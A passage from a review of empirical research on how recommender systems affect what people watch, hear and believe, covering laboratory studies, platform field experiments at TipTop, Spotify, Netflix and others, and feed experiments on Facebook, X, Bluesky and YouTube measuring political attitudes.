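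A few people could also have changed a lot without moving the averages much. Liu and colleagues looked for differences by age, education, political interest and YouTube use and found none, but they acknowledge that they could have missed a small, highly susceptible group. If a group as small as the 0.6% who did most of the extremist viewing in Chen, Nyhan and colleagues' audit moved from one end of the scale to the other, the average would change by only 0.006.

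### People who click with a purpose

Participants may try to control their recommendations as well as respond to them. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) call this strategising in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*. A naive user reacts to each item in whatever way satisfies them most at that moment. A strategic user also considers which items will follow, and chooses the reactions they expect to bring the most satisfaction in total. For example, they might ignore a song they enjoy to avoid getting 20 more like it.

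Cen and colleagues built a music player and analysed the behaviour of 657 people over two five-minute sessions. The player chose every song at random, so participants' behaviour could not affect what they heard. Only the instructions differed. Half of the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the other half believed that the study was about the general public's taste in music. Before the second session, some participants read that the system would give more weight to likes and dislikes, some read that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest received no such information.

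Participants who thought that likes and dislikes mattered most liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought listening time mattered most. The prospect of personal recommendations also led people to like or dislike 3.6 more songs, skip 3.0 more songs within five seconds, and spend less time on each song.

Some of this may be obedience, since people whose instructions mention likes may press the like button because they think the researchers want them to. But Cen and colleagues point out that people who read about listening time used the like and dislike buttons less than people who received no information, although the listening-time instructions didn't mention those buttons. Obedience also doesn't easily explain the effect of expecting recommendations, because each person saw only one description of the study.

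If people press "like" to improve their future recommendations, as Cen and colleagues propose, information about likes should matter more to those who expect recommendations. They found no significant sign of this. They suggest that people already believe likes are the best way to influence a recommender, but it's also possible that the information works partly as a simple prompt.

Participants' comments show that at least some people strategise outside the laboratory. One person gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted more punk. Others keep several accounts or use private browsing so that a stray click won't affect their recommendations. It is unclear how common this is. When Cen and colleagues used ChatGPT to classify the comments, about 47% of participants appeared to strategise on the platforms they use. In another draft, they classified the comments by hand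 and put the figure at about 20%, with a further 38% unclear.

### When a signal looks like a taste

Strategic behaviour is a problem for any simulator that treats every click as a sincere expression of preference. For example, a simulator might assume that someone presses "like" on a song with probability 1/(1 + e^(−v)), where v is how much the song appeals to them. Suppose a listener is indifferent to certain punk songs, so v = 0 and the probability is 50%. They then learn that the recommender uses likes, and because they want more punk in general, they start pressing "like" on these songs 73% of the time. The simulator's estimate of v rises to 1, as if their taste had moved towards these songs. If they later hear that the recommender doesn't use likes, they go back to 50% and the estimate falls back to 0, even though their actual preferences were the same throughout.

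The error can go in either direction. A listener who hides a guilty pleasure will seem to have lost interest in it. Cen and colleagues give the example of a company whose new recommender gets more likes in a test. The company may conclude that people prefer the new recommender, when they are pressing "like" more often to correct it.

This also complicates the test proposed earlier for an induced preference shift, which ends by showing the same items to users of two different recommenders. In Cen and colleagues' study, every group heard songs from the same random pool, but the groups behaved substantially differently because they had different beliefs about the system. A platform running the test would need to ensure that both groups had the same beliefs about how it would use their final choices, or ask them to choose in a setting where those choices did not affect later recommendations.

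### Separate steps and a whole loop

Each of these experiments isolates one step of the process. Adomavicius and colleagues changed a displayed number and measured ratings, Liu and colleagues changed a menu and measured viewing and attitudes, and Cen and colleagues changed people's beliefs about a recommender and measured clicks. All three assigned people to versions at random, so the differences can't be due to the tastes people arrived with. Separating out those tastes is the main difficulty with browsing records.

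None of the experiments retrained a recommender on its participants' responses. The slanted recommender followed the same rule for everyone, whether or not the videos were persuading them. A recommender that learned from responses might find the people who respond and treat them differently, which can make manipulation worthwhile even when most people don't respond, as in the detour example. The joke experiment found that people vary widely in how they respond to a displayed prediction, so such a recommender might be able to exploit those differences.

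The participants also watched and listened alone. Outside the laboratory, someone who sees a video about gun control may send it to a friend, who may agree with it, mock it or send back a different one. Friends can pass on a recommender's influence, as in Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model, or keep a person's opinions from changing, so the effects measured in the laboratory could be smaller or larger than those outside it.

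Longer exposure is the hardest of these to add. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) altered people's own feeds on X for ten days, and did find a change in their feelings towards the other party. Liu and colleagues had trouble recruiting enough people for sessions of under half an hour, both on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and through the polling company YouGov. They doubt that researchers will ever be able to detect much smaller effects under controlled conditions.

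## Field experiments on what people watch, hear and buy

Live services can find participants much more easily than laboratories can. In a field experiment, a service changes what a randomly chosen group of users sees and compares them with the rest, often without telling any of them. With enough users, it can detect far smaller effects. The recommender is real, and people can close the app, which simulated users in most toy models can't do. But services mostly record what people see and do, so researchers have to infer preferences from that record.

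### A feed without personalisation

Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, studied what happens when a platform stops personalising its feed. The platform, which Kalra calls TipTop, is an Indian competitor of TikTok with about 200 million users. From February 2023 until the end of the year, it gave about 2 million randomly chosen users a feed that ignored their tastes, while another 6 million kept the usual feed. The results cover the first month, for 231,814 Hindi-language users who had been active before the experiment.

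Kalra focused mainly on "toxic" posts, meaning those that Google's Perspective software rates as fairly likely to drive people out of a discussion. People with the random feed viewed 27% fewer of these, or about 14 a month instead of 19. They also spent 35% less time on the platform, a drop of about two and a half hours a month.

These averages combine very different people. Kalra divided users into fifths according to how toxic their feeds had been before the experiment.

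| Users | Toxic posts viewed with usual feed | Toxic posts viewed with random feed | Change in all posts viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 10 | 13 | No fall |
| Average | 19 | 14 | −14% |
| Highest fifth | 38 | 19 | −23% |

The random feed gave everyone roughly the mix the platform would show an average user. It therefore made little difference to people with average tastes, while people at either end of the range moved towards the middle.

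The change in the feed's mix reduced toxic exposure at least as much as the reduction in use did, although in the abstract Kalra attributes the fall mainly to reduced use by people with more interest in toxic posts. The number of toxic posts someone views is the number of posts they view times the share that are toxic. Total views fell by 14%, so the toxic share must have fallen by about 15% to give a 27% drop in toxic views (0.86 × 0.85 = 0.73). In the highest fifth, views fell by 23% and the toxic share by about 34%. Most of these heavy viewers didn't leave. They logged in about as often as other users with the random feed but spent less time, and in a later survey they reported spending more time on other platforms.

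Kalra explains the results with a model in which tastes never change. Each user has one number p, the share of toxic posts they would like to see, and the platform supplies a share q. The further q is from p, the fewer posts the user views, with a penalty proportional to

[log(q/p)]².

Under this formula, too much toxicity puts people off in the same way as too little. In the highest fifth, q fell to about 0.66 times its usual level, and viewing fell by 23%. In the lowest fifth, q rose to about 1.3 times its usual level, which should have reduced viewing by roughly 9% if the two groups are otherwise alike, but viewing didn't fall.

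Kalra applies the model's predictions only to people with above-average interest in toxic posts, and offers an explanation unrelated to toxicity for the others. The fifth of people with the least interest in toxic posts come largely for greetings, such as good-morning messages to forward on WhatsApp, which are hard to find on other platforms. The fifth with the most interest are more interested in politics, which they can find elsewhere. One preference dimension is therefore enough to predict whose feed will become more toxic, but not who will cut back.

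### Fewer toxic posts, shared more readily

People with the random feed shared 20% fewer toxic posts, a smaller drop than the 27% fall in viewing. They became 18% more likely to share a toxic post they saw, and the increase was largest in the highest fifth.

This looks a little like the rule in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, in which showing people content they dislike makes them engage more with the content they like. But fixed preferences explain it equally well. Someone who likes to forward two toxic posts a week will forward a larger proportion of those they see if they see fewer. Kalra favours this explanation and estimates that the toxic share of what a user forwards is approximately

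q^0.16 × p^0.84.

If the toxic share of a user's feed halves and their taste stays the same, the toxic share of what they forward falls by only about 10%. The model assumes that tastes are fixed, so this formula can't show that they are.

More independent evidence comes from a survey of more than 8,000 users, which found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups after the experiment and could rule out differences of more than about 5 percentage points. Kalra also collected records of what users did from January to March 2024, after the random feed had ended, which could test the detour directly. If users who had seen random posts for most of a year then engaged more with toxic posts than the control group did, that would be evidence that the random feed had strengthened their taste for such posts. Kalra leaves the longer-term results to future work.

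Carroll and colleagues also used a random feed to define "natural" preference shifts. Their simulated users stay and choose from whatever the feed offers, but people given a random feed on TipTop spent a third less time on the app, and some went to other apps that had their own recommenders. On a real service, other companies' recommenders would therefore partly shape users' preferences under a random feed.

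### When the recommendations stop

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports an older Spotify experiment that kept tracking users after the recommendations ended. It included 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never streamed a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, a shelf near the top of the app offered each of them ten podcasts. For about half, a neural network chose the podcasts using the person's music history. The others saw the podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country.

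Personalisation increased podcast streams by 28.9%. The increase came from more people trying a podcast, as those who would have listened anyway streamed slightly fewer. Streams that began in parts of the app that the experiment had not changed also rose by about 10%. Holtz and colleagues suggest that personalised recommendations may therefore affect preferences.

They then tracked both groups for another two and a half months. The effects, including those in other parts of the app, shrank quickly and in some cases disappeared. Spotify showed podcasts to the two groups about equally often during this period, so the comparison is close to the test proposed earlier, in which people use different recommenders for a while and then get the same options. The result suggests that two weeks of personalised suggestions changed what people listened to without giving them much of a lasting taste for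 it. The test was not very sensitive, though, because the app showed far fewer podcasts after the experiment, which would make a small remaining difference hard to see, and because two weeks is a short time to acquire a taste.

### A reminder to go to sleep

In another experiment, the effects lasted much longer than the intervention. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers it was late and they should go to bed. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, when users in the treatment group opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender added a bonus to the scores of these clips until it had shown the user one of them.

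The change was tiny, since each person got at most one boosted clip on a service that shows the average user about 400 videos a day. In a sample of 200,000 users, half in each group, 18% of the treatment group and 2% of the control group received a reminder. But late-night use in the treatment group rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Total use stayed almost 1% higher for about six weeks after the campaign, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

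Luo and colleagues think the campaign revealed existing demand and retrained the algorithm. Suppose someone would watch 40% of the celebrity clips they were shown, but the recommender estimates 10% and so shows them only one a month. At that rate it gets very little evidence that its estimate is wrong. Luo and colleagues call this an "inaction zone", in which ordinary feedback is too weak to change what the system does. The campaign then puts a celebrity clip in the feed. If the person watches it, the estimate rises and the recommender shows them more clips like it, each of which provides further evidence. The new estimate remains after the week-long bonus ends.

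On this account, the user's preference vector u stays the same, and the system's estimate of it becomes more accurate.

The best evidence for this is the change in what the system recommended. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games took up a 3.9% larger share of recommendations in the treatment group than in the control group, and anime a 2.5% larger share. The shares for cars and books fell by about 2%. Categories generally gained more if people who liked celebrity content had also tended to receive them before the campaign. Time spent on live streams, which the campaign didn't affect, stayed the same.

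Some of the results fit less well. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6% over those eight weeks, much less than games, although it was the category the system had supposedly underestimated. Luo and colleagues report that, as their theory predicts, the campaign had the largest effect on recommendations for people who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content. But none of the differences between groups in that analysis is statistically significant.

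People in the treatment group watched a larger proportion of the recommended videos in nearly every category. A better-trained recommender could cause this by choosing better videos within each category. A change in the users, such as warmer feelings towards the platform, could also cause it, and Luo and colleagues say they can't fully rule this out.

The Spotify experiment gives their account some indirect support. Spotify based its podcast suggestions on data collected before the experiment and didn't update them, so people's responses couldn't change the suggestions during the experiment. The experiment's effects faded, while those on the Chinese platform, where the recommender kept learning, lasted for weeks. The services differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be conclusive, but it suggests that a feedback loop can keep people's behaviour changed even if their preferences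 stay the same.

### Why people follow a recommendation

Most simulations assume a rule for how recommendations affect choices. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, tried to find out what that rule should be. They used MovieLens, a non-commercial website that predicts how people will rate films but doesn't show the films. The analysis covers 1,006 volunteers who took part for up to about six months in 2021.

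For each person, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and randomly divided them into three sets of 250. The site could recommend films from the first set. It used the second set only in surveys, which showed a film's title and poster and asked what rating the person expected to give it and how sure they were. It did neither with the third set. The surveys made people think about a film without telling them that the site recommended it, which separates the effect of exposure from the effect of the information in a recommendation.

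People watched 1.2% of the films that the site neither included in its surveys nor recommended. Including a film in the surveys raised this share by 0.2 percentage points, and recommending it added another 1.8. These figures come from a strict measure that uses people's own reports of when they watched a film. Under a looser measure, based only on when they rated it, the increases were 1.1 and 1.3 points. Recommendations therefore did more than remind people that a film existed, but how much more depends on the measure. A later version of the paper, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), concludes that information matters more than exposure, especially for less experienced users.

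Recommendations also made people look for more information. The chance that someone opened a film's details page rose by 4.5 percentage points, from 1.2%, while including a film in the surveys had no such effect. People who had been very unsure about a film became slightly surer after a recommendation, and the rating they expected moved towards the site's prediction.

These changes in belief were small, however. Even for people who were as unsure as the scale allowed, the expected rating moved only about 0.06 stars closer to the prediction. An extra star of expected rating goes with an increase of about one percentage point in the chance of watching a film, so 0.06 stars would account for less than 0.1 points. The reduction in uncertainty would add a similar amount, for a total of perhaps a tenth of the effect of a recommendation. The true contribution of beliefs is probably larger, because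 the follow-up surveys only measured beliefs about films that people still hadn't watched. If a recommendation led someone to watch a film straight away, the surveys did not record the change in their belief.

By Freitas-Groff's definition, none of this is a change in preferences, only in information.

The experiment also suggests how to make simulated users more realistic. In Mansoury and colleagues' simulation, users accept a film with a probability that depends only on its position in a list. The real users watched only about 3% of the recommended films and were more likely to watch those they expected to enjoy. Watching a film also changed what they expected of similar films, as in Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar's model, which arranges films in a circle. A recommendation alone didn't have this effect. The volunteers had each rated between 100 and 3,000 films, so they were more committed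 than most viewers.

The MovieLens experiment compared films that the site expected each person to like about equally. A commercial recommender also gains by choosing which users see each title. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates this gain for Netflix, using a fitted model checked against a randomised experiment. It separates the effect of showing a title to any user from the additional effect of showing it to users who are especially likely to respond. The additional effect was seven times as large as the first, whereas the two would be almost equal with matrix factorisation, an older method. Modern recommenders therefore depend heavily on differences between users, which many toy models leave out.

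### A better recommender at Netflix

Netflix has also tested whether better recommendations concentrate viewing on a few hits. Aridor, Chou and colleagues, who all worked at Netflix, analysed a 60-day experiment with 8.56 million subscribers in early 2025 (*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, 2026). One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix released during the period.

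The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each title's share of recommendations or viewing. The index is 0.1 (10 × 0.1²) if ten titles each have a tenth of the viewing, and 0.83 if one title has 91% and the other nine have 1% each. The improvements reduced the index by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for viewing. A 1.2% fall is about the same as going from 100 equally popular titles to 101.

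The share of viewing that went to the most popular 5% of titles fell. Nearly all of the lost share went to moderately popular titles, those between the bottom half and the top 5%. Subscribers also watched 0.37% more hours and played 1.2% more distinct titles.

Aridor, Chou and colleagues explain this with a simple model. When a recommender has little evidence about whether someone would like a less popular title, it recommends a hit instead. A better recommender needs less evidence, so it does this less often. Moderately popular titles benefit most because they have enough viewers for the system to learn from, while the least popular half still have too few.

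This experiment shows changes in exposure and behaviour. It provides little evidence about whether preferences changed, because viewers with fixed tastes would also watch more moderately popular titles if Netflix became better at finding the ones that suited them.

### Narrowing, convergence and concentration

The table compares what the earlier simulations predict about narrowing, convergence and concentration with what happened at Spotify and Netflix.

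| Change | Simulations | Spotify | Netflix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's choices narrow | Results differ | Yes, by 11.5% among listeners | No, 1.2% more titles played |
| People's choices converge | Usually | No, 6% more different | Not reported |
| Popular items gain share | Often | No, Gini coefficient falls from 0.69 to 0.64 | No, concentration falls by 1.2% |

Whether personalisation seems to have narrowed podcast listening at Spotify depends on whom we count. Holtz and colleagues measured how evenly each person's listening was spread over 13 categories, such as comedy and true crime. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, this measure was 11.5% lower with personalisation. But personalisation also attracted new listeners, and anyone who tries a single podcast in one category scores zero, the lowest possible score. New listeners could therefore lower the average even if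 nobody's listening narrowed. If we also count non-listeners, with a score of zero, average diversity is 21% higher with personalisation. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect separately for people who would have listened anyway. That estimate was also negative, so personalisation probably did narrow these people's listening.

It may not be typical. Holtz and colleagues cite an experiment by Claussen and colleagues in which personalisation narrowed what people read on a news site. They also cite one by Lee and Hosanagar in which recommendations maintained or slightly increased the variety of each person's purchases but reduced diversity across all customers. Lee and Hosanagar's result is close to what *The Diversity Paradox revisited* simulated for Amazon.

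The results on convergence agree in direction with Chaney and colleagues' simulation when the baselines match, although they seem to contradict the simulations more directly. Spotify found that personalised suggestions made users less alike than a list of popular podcasts did. In the simulation, a popularity ranking made random pairs of users more alike than any other recommender did, so the simulation also predicts that personalisation will make people less alike than a popularity ranking would.

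Differences in baselines also explain much of the disagreement about concentration. In *When Personalization Expands Markets* (Sohn, Kim and Lee, 2026), a service that publishes content in instalments replaced popularity-based recommendations with personalised ones in an experiment with 400,000 users. Over 91 days, total and paid consumption rose and concentration fell. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* compared full reliance on recommendations with no recommendations at all. No experiment at Netflix or Spotify made that comparison. Netflix replaced a good recommender with a slightly better one, so the 1.2% fall is not evidence that recommenders as a whole spread viewing out.

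The sizes of the effects also can't be compared directly. With one recommender, the simulated Gini coefficient for Amazon sales rose by 0.24, nearly five times the decrease of 0.05 at Spotify. But the simulated increase came from two years of shopping in which customers follow every recommendation, while Spotify changed one shelf for two weeks. Heavy reliance on recommendations can be realistic, since about 80% of viewing on Netflix starts from them, but nobody has tested experimentally whether real sales on Amazon would become as concentrated as the simulated ones.

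The random feed on TipTop comes closest to an experiment without a personalised recommender. With the usual feed, people in the highest fifth viewed 28 more toxic posts a month than people in the lowest fifth. With the random feed, the gap was only 6, so personalisation made people's exposure to toxic posts much less alike. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, random recommendations gave people the least in common. The results differ because the simulation counted individual items, while the experiment counted a type of content. Two people with random feeds will see few of the same posts, but over a month they will see a similar mix of subjects.

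## Field experiments on political attitudes

Since 2020, several research teams have altered the real feeds of thousands of people and then surveyed them about their political views, because likes and watch time don't show whether those views have changed.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Around the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to compare its recommenders with a feed that showed the newest posts first. They randomly assigned about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users to either the newest-first feed or their usual one (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

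On both platforms, people given the chronological feed spent much less time and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends. But their political attitudes did not differ detectably from the control group's. These attitudes included affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. The experiment was large enough to detect a change in affective polarisation of about 0.03 standard deviations.

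Meta's partners ran other experiments at the same time. Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization* reports that showing people less from like-minded sources didn't change how they rated the candidates, and that removing reshared posts only reduced their knowledge of the news. Neil Malhotra, who worked on the research, thinks political attitudes may be slow to change. People with a duller feed may also spend less time on it and more on cable television or other websites.

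In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) object that the control group's feed changed during the experiment. Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's recommender, meant to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. Using a different dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy news fell by about 24% as a share of news views in this period.

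Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the usual Facebook feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes reduced such content by 24% throughout the experiment, the normal recommender would have shown about 22% less than the chronological feed, since 0.591/0.76 is 0.78. This estimate is rough because the changes didn't cover the whole experiment and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. But it suggests that the normal recommender would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, though perhaps by a smaller margin than the experiment found.

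Courthouse News reported that *Science* published a reply from the original researchers alongside the criticism. Their paper had already acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results, and Malhotra had said that the findings apply only to the algorithms of autumn 2020. This limitation matters for the attitude results too, because if the emergency changes removed the posts most likely to polarise people, the experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually mild recommender.

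An unranked feed is also an imperfect baseline. One expert quoted by Tech Policy Press points out that the posts available to a Facebook user need ranking to make a reasonable feed, because otherwise the people and groups who post most often dominate it.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Most people in the Meta experiments had been using a ranked feed before the researchers removed it. If a recommender changes people early on and the change lasts, removing it later will show no effect. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* by switching an algorithm on as well as off.

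In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. Researchers recruited active American users through YouGov, without X's involvement, and 4,965 completed the study. Before it began, 76% used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds, paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and then surveyed them. About 85% said they had mostly or always complied.

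The table shows the percentage of each group who gave each answer. For policy priorities, it shows the average share of Republican priorities, such as immigration and crime, that people adopted.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed with algorithm | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Calls investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
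| Has a negative view of Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Turning on the algorithm shifted policy priorities by 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7), views of the Trump investigations by 5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2), and views of Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, by 7.4 points (1.8 to 13.0). These intervals are wide because only 1,206 participants had started with the chronological feed.

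Switching the algorithm on moved an index of all the questions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off changed the index by only 0.02, with an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. If switching off had undone the effect of switching on, the change would have been about −0.12, which is outside that interval, so the asymmetry is unlikely to be due to chance.

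This result could still be due to differences between the starting groups, because people had chosen their original feeds. The chronological users were slightly older and better educated, and more of them used X for news. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for such differences, but they can't rule out differences in personality. Someone who bothers to change a default setting may also respond differently to a new feed.

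The two feeds differed fairly little in political slant. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while liberal posts made up 33.0% and 32.0%. The sources differed much more. Posts from news organisations made up 11.3% of the algorithmic feed and 26.7% of the chronological one, while posts from political activists made up 27.3% and 21.5%. A model that records only each post's left-right position would leave out most of these differences.

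### A changed mind or a changed feed

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to changes in whom people follow. People who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of activists, but no more likely to follow liberal ones. Posts from these accounts then appear in the chronological feed too. By the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds available to people who had switched than in those of people who had never switched.

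People who switched the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed. They kept following many of the accounts the algorithm might have led them to.

This explanation is plausible but partly inferred. No participant switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the evidence that the effect persists comes from different people, and the researchers never observed those people's first experience of the algorithm. The numbers are also small, as about 560 of the people who started with the chronological feed shared their account names, and the rise from 8.0% to 11.7% represents about ten people.

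The accounts someone follows are part of their surroundings, and following a new one may reflect only new information, like Freitas-Groff's newly discovered YouTube channel. People answered the survey without a feed in front of them, so their answers are harder to explain this way and reflect a change in attitudes, at least a temporary one.

It is less clear whether those attitudes would last if the new accounts disappeared. Suppose the feed shifts someone's attitude by 0.03 standard deviations each week, and a quarter of the accumulated change fades each week. The change levels off at 0.03/0.25 = 0.12 standard deviations. If the person switches the algorithm off but keeps accounts that supply 90% of the weekly shift, the change falls only to 0.108, a difference too small for this experiment to detect. If the accounts also disappear and the weekly shift stops, only 13% of the change remains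 after seven weeks.

These numbers are invented, but they suggest a useful test. Researchers could ask a random half of the people who had switched to the algorithm to unfollow every account they had added since, then survey both halves two months later. If the attitudes of those asked to unfollow returned to where they began, the feed had been sustaining the change.

Experiments in which people leave a platform are a rough version of this test, because those people also stop seeing the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. A similar experiment during the 2020 election found almost no effect on polarisation, though deactivation may have slightly reduced support for Trump.

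### What one axis would predict

In a model that gives each user a single left-right position, every political answer depends on that position. Suppose the algorithm moves people to the right, and partisanship depends on their position half as strongly as the index of policy and news questions does. The index moved by 0.12, so partisanship should have moved by 0.06. But the combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation moved by −0.004, with an interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.03.

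This comparison isn't exact, because affective polarisation doesn't have to rise when people move right. But self-reported partisanship didn't change significantly either, probably because party loyalty changes more slowly than opinions about the news. Attitudes can therefore be correlated across a population without changing together in one person, so a model would need at least two variables that change at different speeds.

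The lasting effect is less of a problem for a one-axis model. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, interest that passes a threshold can keep growing on its own, so the change could persist after the recommender is removed. But in Davidson and Ye's model, opinions keep responding to what people currently see. That model would have to include a list of followed accounts to explain why switching the algorithm off had so little effect.

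In one-axis models, personalised feeds also tend to push the two sides apart, but X's algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts for everyone, from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and Independents. Although the increase was larger for Democrats, the change in attitudes seems to have come from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved.

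If that is right, Democrats neither warmed to conservative posts, as Krueger and colleagues' rule implies they would, nor reacted against them, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's rule implies. The result is closer to Schweighofer and colleagues' first model, in which people whose opinions are too far apart don't influence each other. But Gauthier and colleagues warn that their sample was too small to compare groups reliably.

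### Rankings designed to reduce hostility

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternatives to engagement-based recommenders, none of them a chronological feed, on Facebook, Reddit and X. They used a browser extension that rearranged, replaced or added posts before people saw them. The analysis covers 9,386 Americans who took part between September 2024 and February 2025.

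Effects in the table are in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level. The last column combines questions about good and bad experiences on the platforms, such as learning something useful.

| Ranking | What it did | Affective polarisation | User experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved compassionate, curious or well-reasoned posts up | −0.015 | −0.025 |
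| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved insults, threats and outrage down | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ideologically surprising ones | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

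Affective polarisation fell under all five rankings, but the differences between them could easily be due to chance. Add News did not improve people's knowledge of the news, although the researchers had designed it to. Taken together, the rankings reduced daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and of Reddit by 0.20, while use of X rose by 0.32. Less hostile content therefore doesn't always reduce the time people spend on a platform.

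The overall result is rather fragile. Its p-value is about 0.02, and Stray and colleagues preregistered ten main outcomes, so it would not remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties also shrank by 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale, but that change is significant only at the 10% level. Among people who had not used X in the two weeks before the experiment, polarisation fell by 0.015, which was not significant. That estimate is too imprecise to show that the effect was confined to X.

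The fall of 0.027 is also slightly below what Guess and colleagues could reliably detect, so their null result is compatible with it even if we ignore the differences between the experiments.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* found a change of about 2.1 degrees after ten days on X. If small effects added up over time, Stray and colleagues' months-long experiment should have found a much larger change. The comparison is loose because the interventions differed and Stray and colleagues couldn't alter what people saw on their phones. But the results are consistent with an effect that mostly appears early and then levels off, which Liu and colleagues' short laboratory sessions could not test.

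### Movement that a left-right score would hide

Researchers need to measure policy views and feelings about the parties separately to detect changes in both. If Democrats and Republicans each became 1.5 degrees less hostile to the other side without changing their policy views, a study that measured only left-right position would find no effect. On X, opinions about policy and the news changed, but feelings about the parties did not.

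People's beliefs about one another can also change while their own behaviour stays the same. William Brady's team studied 2,000 users of Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. Participants used an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed, or one that reduced the influence of people who post constantly and made toxic posts less likely to appear. Northwestern University announced the results in May 2026 in *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content*.

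Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party and underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. But what they posted, liked and shared did not change significantly.

*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady, 2026) is a Registered Report, meaning that reviewers assessed the plan before the study began. This makes it harder to pick the most striking outcomes afterwards. However, the study used Bluesky, whose users lean left, so the results may not apply to a more politically mixed network.

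A feed can also match what people click on better than what they want to see. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) showed 806 Twitter users the first ten tweets from their engagement-based feed and the first ten from a chronological one. The tweets appeared in random order, so people rated each one without knowing in advance which feed it would come from.

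Among political tweets, 62% of those chosen by the algorithm expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. The shares expressing hostility to the other side were 46% and 38%. People said the algorithm's tweets made them feel worse about their opponents (by 0.17 standard deviations). They slightly preferred its tweets overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones (by 0.18 standard deviations).

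These reactions are to single tweets and may fade within minutes. They are compatible with Guess and colleagues' null result, which was about people's general feelings toward the parties. They also support Kleinberg and colleagues' distinction between what people respond to and what they want on reflection.

Milli and colleagues then reordered the same tweets according to what people said they wanted to see. Anger and hostility fell, mainly because there were fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Following people's stated preferences could therefore make a feed more pleasant but also more one-sided. The test chose from only about 20 tweets per person, so a platform with millions of posts might be able to offer polite disagreement instead.

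The last of these experiments tested influencing the recommender separately from influencing the user. Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) recruited 2,142 frequent YouTube users for a month in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*. For one group, a browser extension played videos from balanced news channels in a hidden tab, so YouTube treated these people as if they watched more news. Another group saw a banner about the benefits of news, with a link to YouTube's news section.

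The hidden videos increased how much news YouTube recommended and how much people watched, and the increase lasted after the extension stopped playing them. Conservatives in particular began to watch a more politically varied mix. The banner had no observable effect. Yu and colleagues also found that recommendations affected viewing more than viewing affected later recommendations.

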